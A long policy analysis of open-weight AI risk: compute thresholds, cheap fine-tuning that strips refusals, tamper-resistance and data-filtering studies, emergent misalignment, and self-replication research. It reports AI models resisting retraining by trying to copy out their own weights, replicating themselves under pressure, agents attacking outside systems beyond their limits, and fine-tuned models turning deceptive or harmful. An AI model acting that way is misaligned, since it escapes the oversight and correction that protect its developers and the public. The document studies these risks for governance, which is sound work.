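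In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare article from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government could do this because Anthropic is a known company that runs its models on a service it can switch off. Neither is true of a group that runs downloaded weights on its own chips.

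By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the major frontier AI bills. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, described three of them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both measures could help with open-weight models from American developers, because the regulator could act before the weights are public. They would do little about someone who modifies the weights after release, or about weights from China.

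The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines dangerous AI by its traits rather than by compute. It would outlaw superintelligent AI as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that this would criminalise AI that already exists. A definition by traits avoids relying on compute, which is a poor guide to danger, and it could outlaw a small project that a compute threshold would exempt. But it would be hard to enforce against such a project, because inspectors would have to find a model before they could check it for forbidden traits, and they couldn't detect those traits from electricity use.

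### A treaty with much lower thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed far stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (all training after the first large stage) above 10²³ FLOP. It would allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring. Countries would also have to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in declared facilities, where inspectors could check its use. No government has adopted the proposal.

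The limit on clusters would cover far more actors than the limits on training. It would apply to anyone with more than two ordinary servers, including most startups and many university groups, however they used the chips. It is the only rule discussed here that would cover a small actor just for owning hardware.

Even so, it would miss the fine-tuning example. Sixteen H100s at 40% efficiency would finish that job in two and a half hours, but would need 18 days to reach the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins. It might also miss Kimi K3. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at the same speed, so the 16 H200s on which a user reported running Kimi K3 are exactly at the limit, not above it.

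The table compares these thresholds with the fine-tuning example. The last column shows how long 300 chips would take to reach each threshold at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| Threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the example | Time on 300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: monitoring begins | 10²² | 170 | 1 day |
| Draft treaty: ban on post-training | 10²³ | 1,700 | 10 days |
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ | 1,700 | 10 days |
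| Draft treaty: ban on training | 10²⁴ | 17,000 | 3 months |
| EU: modifier of Kimi K2.5 becomes a provider | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 34,000 | 6 months |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 170,000 | 2.6 years |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed): fine-tuned model counts as new | 3 × 10²⁵ | 520,000 | 8 years |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 1.7 million | 26 years |

A small actor with 300 chips could therefore exceed several of the lower thresholds by training for weeks or months, but it would have little reason to train that long if a few days of fine-tuning were enough.

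### Criticism of compute thresholds

Critics have other objections to compute thresholds, several of which also apply to small projects. In an article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Since then, developers have learned to gain much more from later stages of training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of the original compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute. That is below the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines, so a company that did the same to someone else's model would not become a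 provider.

Distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one, causes a similar problem because most rules count the compute used to train the new model but not the compute used to train the stronger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, but Biden's order did not. Tools such as web search and programming environments can also make a model more capable without further training.

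*Beyond Training* cites four ways, listed by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier-level system while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more compute for inference. The first three start from an existing model, and open-weight releases make such models available to everyone.

Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute. None of them has an independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate or that a developer has declared all its training runs. Large companies have staff, investors and customers who might expose a false report. Few people know about a small group's work, although cloud providers could check their customers.

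### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom's veto, also defends compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. It adds that a regulator should impose restrictions only where tests of the models above the threshold give it reason to, and that the threshold could rise if a generation of models turned out to be harmless.

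The article mainly argues that the alternatives to a compute threshold are worse. Without a threshold, someone would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which would ruin many startups and mostly confirm that the models are harmless. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other ways to classify models, including test scores, revenue, and the number of users or parameters. According to Transformer, alternatives such as user numbers or spending track a model's abilities less well than compute does, and regulators can often measure them only after release. These points are convincing, and they apply even more strongly to fine-tuned models because there are far more of them.

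Transformer also calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that a company would evade the rules by training a frontier model in secret, because the company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government, with a good chance of getting caught. That argument still holds for training on that scale, but it doesn't apply to a project that costs a few hundred or even a few thousand dollars and that no rule requires anyone to report.

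Thresholds may still help indirectly against small actors. If dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, testing those models shows what open-weight models will probably be able to do some months later. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly argues that frontier development in general can give others time to prepare defences before an ability spreads. The amount of time depends on the capability lag.

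The same article in Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should rise over time to cover only the frontier, or fall because better methods let smaller models reach the same abilities. Kumar and Manning show that a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year, a number that a small office could handle. A threshold low enough to cover the fine-tuning example would apply to any job that keeps one server of eight chips busy for five hours, and such jobs are routine at universities and small companies.

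## What can a small group change in a released model?

Fine-tuning a released model on one server for a few days stays far below every compute threshold now in force, so a small group can do it without breaking or even meeting a rule. It might do so to remove the model's safeguards, so that the model helps with requests it was trained to refuse. Or it might try to add a dangerous skill that the model lacks. Small groups can already remove safeguards cheaply and reliably. Adding skill is harder, and the best public test of it used a model that is now well out of date. (Fine-tuning can also change a model's aims, which is a separate problem.)

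### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. Its developer then teaches it to refuse harmful requests, using far less training. This second stage changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves the knowledge largely in place. Someone can therefore remove the refusals by training the model a little more to comply, without teaching it anything about weapons or hacking.

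Research on how these networks work internally supports this. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues reported that refusals depended on one simple pattern in a model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, OpenAI could respond by screening the data that customers submitted, but nobody can screen what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

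Developers have since tried to make safeguards more durable, without much success. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and listed 16 unsolved problems. They report that researchers can consistently undo the best safety training within dozens of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The same is true of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget a subject. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a defence can do is make that fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

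### A test of 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest measurement so far. It tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Most of the attacks were forms of fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran. For each model and attack, a search program tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers.

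They scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They also required the model to keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This requirement matters because crude tampering can make a model compliant but little use for most tasks. When they searched without it, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model became very compliant, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

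With the condition in place, each of the 21 models still scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models were not very safe to begin with, including a Mistral model that scored 0.64 before it was attacked. Five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering, and these failed too.

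The study has two limits. A high score shows that a model is willing to help, not that its help would work, because a convincing answer can be wrong. And the 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3. Hossain and colleagues ran a few trials on larger models, which were no safer. With 64 harmful examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter relatives. People with a single graphics card, however, don't have enough memory to fine-tune the largest models.

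### How much the leading models refuse as released

For some dangerous work, a released model may have no refusals to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests with it.

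CAISI got more mixed results for the same model, GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used a published jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten long tasks that involved writing exploits without any mention of a victim. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison.

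The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly stated bad intentions, which a criminal can leave out. Kimi K3 was similarly permissive in July. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

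Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web notes that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers of those models can patch the jailbreaks and close the accounts of people who keep trying to find more. Z.ai can do the same only for people who use its own service.

The filters on closed models are programs separate from the weights. A developer could publish such filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users could trivially switch them off. Any protection for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights.

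### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Removing refusals only gives a user access to what the model can already do. To find out how much an attacker could add to a model's abilities, OpenAI attacked its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. At the rental prices used earlier, a million dollars would rent 300 chips for about four and a half months, so this budget is at the upper end of what a small actor could afford.

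The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did as well as before on difficult science questions.

They then trained one version of the model for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking. They compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

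In biology, the training raised scores substantially. On one set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts. Most of the gains came from removing refusals and from the browser, and a smaller part came from improved ability in biology. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on four further tests by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

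The training barely improved the model's hacking ability. The researchers used 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions, but the model's score on harder, professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, both the model and o3 failed every simulated network attack. Training the model on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, a form of distillation, didn't help much either. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

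They found two reasons for the poor result. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. It also failed mostly for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Training on hacking challenges did not fix these general weaknesses.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, since it wanted to release the model. But few outsiders could have mounted a stronger attack, because Wallace and colleagues used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

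### What this says about the models of 2026

The test shows that in 2025 a well-equipped attacker could not make a middling open-weight model first-rate at hacking by fine-tuning it. It also suggests, more generally, that specialised training achieves little when a model lacks the basic ability to carry out long tasks.

That second point makes the result hard to apply to current models, because the weakness that held gpt-oss back has largely gone. Irregular found Kimi K3 particularly effective at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. The model built its own tools, diagnosed failures and checked each stage before going on. It also completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. AISI's network was different from OpenAI's, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but Kimi K3 was clearly more persistent than gpt-oss.

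Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can add to a released model. Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing the architecture, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios reports that Z.ai let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Two months after GLM-5.2's release, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat the leading American models in Z.ai's comparison.

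Moonshot's models improved even more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploit writing. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro made three months later solved 90.5%.

Both companies started from models whose weights anyone could download, so a small group could have started from the same models, though without the companies' resources. Moonshot hasn't said how much compute it used. If it used a fifth of Kimi K3's pre-training compute, the proportion that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the same work would probably take 300 chips six months or more. However, Moonshot trained its model on hundreds of kinds of task, and a group interested only in hacking could leave most of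 them out. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence about whether such a group would fail today.

Good training data is harder to produce for biology than for hacking. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a model can be trained in hacking without human supervision. Checking advice about growing a virus takes a laboratory or an expert. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data is a serious obstacle to attackers in general.

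Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why their attack may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models that nobody had fine-tuned in the same way, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models. They thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

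As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing malicious fine-tuning before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most promising countermeasure is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. If a model was never trained on texts about making pathogens more harmful, an attacker can't recover that knowledge by removing the model's refusals. The attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

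For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on such texts for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted the attacks throughout, and did more than ten times better than earlier defences applied after pre-training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not harm the models' other abilities, but it also removed many harmless documents.

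This is the best result so far for any safeguard on an open-weight model, but the attack used little compute. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens would take one chip about nine hours at the speed assumed earlier, and a patient attacker could train for much longer on more text. The experiment also measured biological knowledge through test questions, which are only a limited guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It is unclear how well the method would work for a model hundreds of times larger. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might relearn a subject faster, or work out parts of it from related material that the filter let through.

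OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological texts out of the pre-training data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology, perhaps because half the material was still plenty to learn from.

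Casper and colleagues, who include some of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, conclude that the details of the filtering matter a great deal. Across the studies they review, filtering worked best when developers removed a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, because the knowledge an attacker needs overlaps closely with what a programmer or defender needs.

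### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro after noticing that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general programming tasks.

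It then compared the filtered version with one trained on the unfiltered data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each version received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one on 81.0%.

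The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still succeeded more than twice as often as Kimi K3. The filtering probably had a limited effect because much of exploit writing is ordinary programming skill applied to an unusual purpose. Moonshot also began filtering only after Kimi K3's pre-training, so it could only limit what the later stages added.

An attacker could also try to restore what Moonshot left out by fine-tuning the model on security tasks again, but the comparison covers only the model as released. Moonshot also reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so a criminal who wanted the model best at hacking could download that one instead. Filtering by one developer gives little protection while others release comparable models without it.

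Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability. According to Maier, the company considers Kimi K3.1 Pro acceptable because it is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That rule would allow open-weight models to become steadily more dangerous, as long as closed ones stay slightly ahead. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if each developer asks only whether its model adds much to what is already available, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking like a mistake.

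### Models that can look information up

A model can use information it did not learn in training if a text supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a text that contained the answer. In OpenAI's test, the browser was one of the two main sources of improvement in biology. Filtering alone would therefore not stop an attacker who supplies the right documents.

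Filtering the training data may still make the attacker's work harder. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment the model received the relevant text, but in practice someone has to find it, recognise that it is correct and fill in what it omits. Human experts search for specialist information better than other people do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

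Some unlearning methods stopped models from using dangerous information in a document, but fine-tuning removed that protection. Filtering withstands a good deal of fine-tuning but fails when the model can read the information in a document. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that both stops a model from using such information and survives tampering.

The evidence on whether looking things up helps a model hack is mixed. gpt-oss rarely used its browser in the hacking tests, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of cases. But that model had trouble following any plan for long. Irregular observed that Kimi K3 solved several challenges by adapting publicly known exploit techniques to new conditions. A capable model with access to descriptions of such techniques might regain much of what Moonshot's filtering removed.

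### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives before the harmful behaviour returns. Developers of new defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. This is partly because developers tend to test their defences against a few attacks with fixed settings, while a real attacker would try many.

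Hossain and colleagues therefore applied seven published defences to three models and attacked the defended models with the same thorough search as before. No defence both resisted the attacks and left the model useful. The best, TAR, reduced the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences damaged the Llama models so badly that they scored 7–9% on MMLU-Pro, about the same as random guessing, and the damaged models still complied with many harmful requests after an attack.

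The defences did better against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After the researchers adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company avoid damaging a model's safeguards by accident when fine-tuning it for customer service, but it would not stop anyone who meant to remove them.

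Counting steps is also a crude measure, because steps differ in size and some settings do more damage per step. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single number. Most tests compare only the start and the end. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a good measure of this kind would be incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can often get around its safeguards by manipulating prompts or the model's internal activity. These methods take fewer resources than training and leave the weights unchanged.

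Safeguards should be judged by how much money, time and skill an attacker needs to remove them, and by that standard even the strongest are weak. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that anyone can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. The cost of removing a safeguard is also capped by the cost of training a similar model without it, and training costs are falling.

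### Holding part of a model back

Because safeguards inside the weights are fragile, Casper and colleagues also consider more limited releases. A developer might first give the model to a few users, watch for unexpected uses and publish the weights later, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, but its protection ends once the weights are published.

Other schemes would let the developer keep some control permanently. In a split deployment, the user runs most of the model and the developer runs the rest on its own servers. Sending every request back and forth slows the model, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer could also tie a model to special secure chips, but few users own them. Or it could publish the weights in encrypted form, so that the model works only on inputs that the developer has prepared. Current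 methods for this handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is at least tens of thousands of times larger.

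## Can a small project produce a misaligned or self-spreading AI?

When a criminal removes a model's refusals, the model follows orders and the danger comes from the criminal's plans, whereas a misaligned system can do harm that nobody planned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a misaligned system as one that pursues objectives its developers did not intend. It uses "loss of control" for cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

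Misaligned systems are harder to detect than planned crimes. A gang planning a cyberattack has a motive and something to hide, and the police have experience looking for both. A startup that accidentally trains a misaligned model buys the same chips and data as its competitors. Its staff can't warn anyone about a problem they haven't noticed, and the model may behave well whenever someone tests it.

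### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of narrow training can make a model misaligned more generally, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the replies did not mention the flaws. After the training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

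The rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

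Betley and colleagues also ran two control experiments. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the users in the examples had requested for teaching. The security flaws in the code alone therefore don't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the replies harm a user who has no reason to expect it.

Training on other kinds of bad data can also cause misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked the model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

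*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes similar tests on four open-weight models. Training on data with errors in mathematics, code or medicine made all four more dishonest. So did training on conversations that biased users had rated highly. A small company could easily make that mistake, because customer ratings are a cheap source of training data.

### Effects on open-weight models

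Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, a second copy of each on secure code. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would threaten the traitor with a gun.

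The table shows how many points lower the copy trained on insecure code scored in each of two runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.1* | 4.4* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.0* | 1.2* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.0 | 2.1* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.3 | 2.3* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.3 | 1.0* |
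| Seven others | 4–120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and larger models tended to show larger effects. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.1, so if the pattern continues at that size, Kimi K3 would be at least as susceptible as DeepSeek-V3.1.

Smaller models can also become misaligned if the training data is more directly harmful. In work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. A related 8-billion-parameter model showed between 0% and 9% after the medical training. The data sets can be small. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists 1,247 harmful medical examples in its training set.

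Such training takes very little compute. Schreiber and Goldstein used low-rank adaptation on 5,400 code examples. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on Kimi K2.5 would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the compute in the earlier fine-tuning example, which was already below every threshold.

### Causes and possible cures

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that split the activity into about two million patterns called features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed those answers.

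This suggests that the bad examples bring out a type of character the model learned to imitate during pre-training, rather than teaching it new aims. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model, without any fine-tuning, made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

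*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With examples of equal length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The experiments gave only limited evidence of a lasting change inside the models.

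Other researchers report that this misalignment can be removed or avoided with little effort. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the task first and become misaligned later. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

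However, some of these cures may only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training examples, it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time.

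They also tried to remove the misalignment by training on harmless examples afterwards. After 10,000 of these, models trained on insecure code could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained a hint of programming. Dubiński and colleagues even found misalignment of this kind in GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code for teaching purposes, which Betley and colleagues had used as a harmless control. Early stopping had a similar weakness in at least one case. Under hostile prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained version.

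### Whether such models could do serious harm

None of these experiments produced a model that steadily worked toward a harmful goal. Most of them score short answers to single questions, and the bad answers have no common aim. The researchers do check that the answers make sense. Wang and colleagues, for example, discarded incoherent ones. When they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong advice, it became both more misaligned and more incoherent as training went on, so they chose versions with less than 5% incoherent answers. Giving a sensible answer to one question is still much easier than carrying out a plan that takes days.

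If a misaligned agent takes 200 steps to finish a job, and each step has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, about 87% of jobs will include at least one harmful step. But a plan that needs 20 harmful steps in a row would almost never succeed. Real steps are not independent, because an agent reads what it has already done and tends to continue in the same way. This could make long harmful plans more likely than in this calculation, but the experiments on emergent misalignment do not show how much.

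Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated most of the properties "weakly plausible" and none higher. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence and are a poor guide to how likely the danger is. They are also out of date for current systems, since the studies cover models only up to mid-2025.

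For now, accidental misalignment in a small project would probably lead to scattered damage, such as bad advice or security holes in customers' software. The damage could be greater if the project lets its model act unsupervised with access to important systems. Laboratories with large safety teams have not solved this problem either. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes how OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face this year.

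### Agents with deliberately harmful aims

The simplest way to make a destructive agent is to write the aim into its instructions and use a model that does not refuse, which requires no bad training data. Someone could also fine-tune the model or strengthen a harmful feature, as Vetter and colleagues did.

Models have also shown self-preserving behaviour in tests without being directly told to, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents saying the company would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy its own weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves when they had access to a group of servers and came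 under pressure in their work.

Specific circumstances triggered these attempts, and AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. A person who wants a self-preserving agent would therefore currently have to give it a motive, but this seems easy to do.

Such an agent begins as a criminal's tool, and its creator may leave the usual traces while preparing it. But if the agent can keep running and spread without its creator, arresting the creator will not stop it, because every copy still has the harmful aim in its instructions.

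### What a self-spreading system has to do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed this danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". It treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Barnett, who draws on METR's analysis, adds that not every such system would be dangerous, since some might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm.

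In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting a copy of the model's weights out, installing the copy on other computers, and keeping it running there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. But RepliBench tests each skill separately, so it does not show whether a model can combine them. AISI's overall measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

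In another early study, an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target computer. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results.

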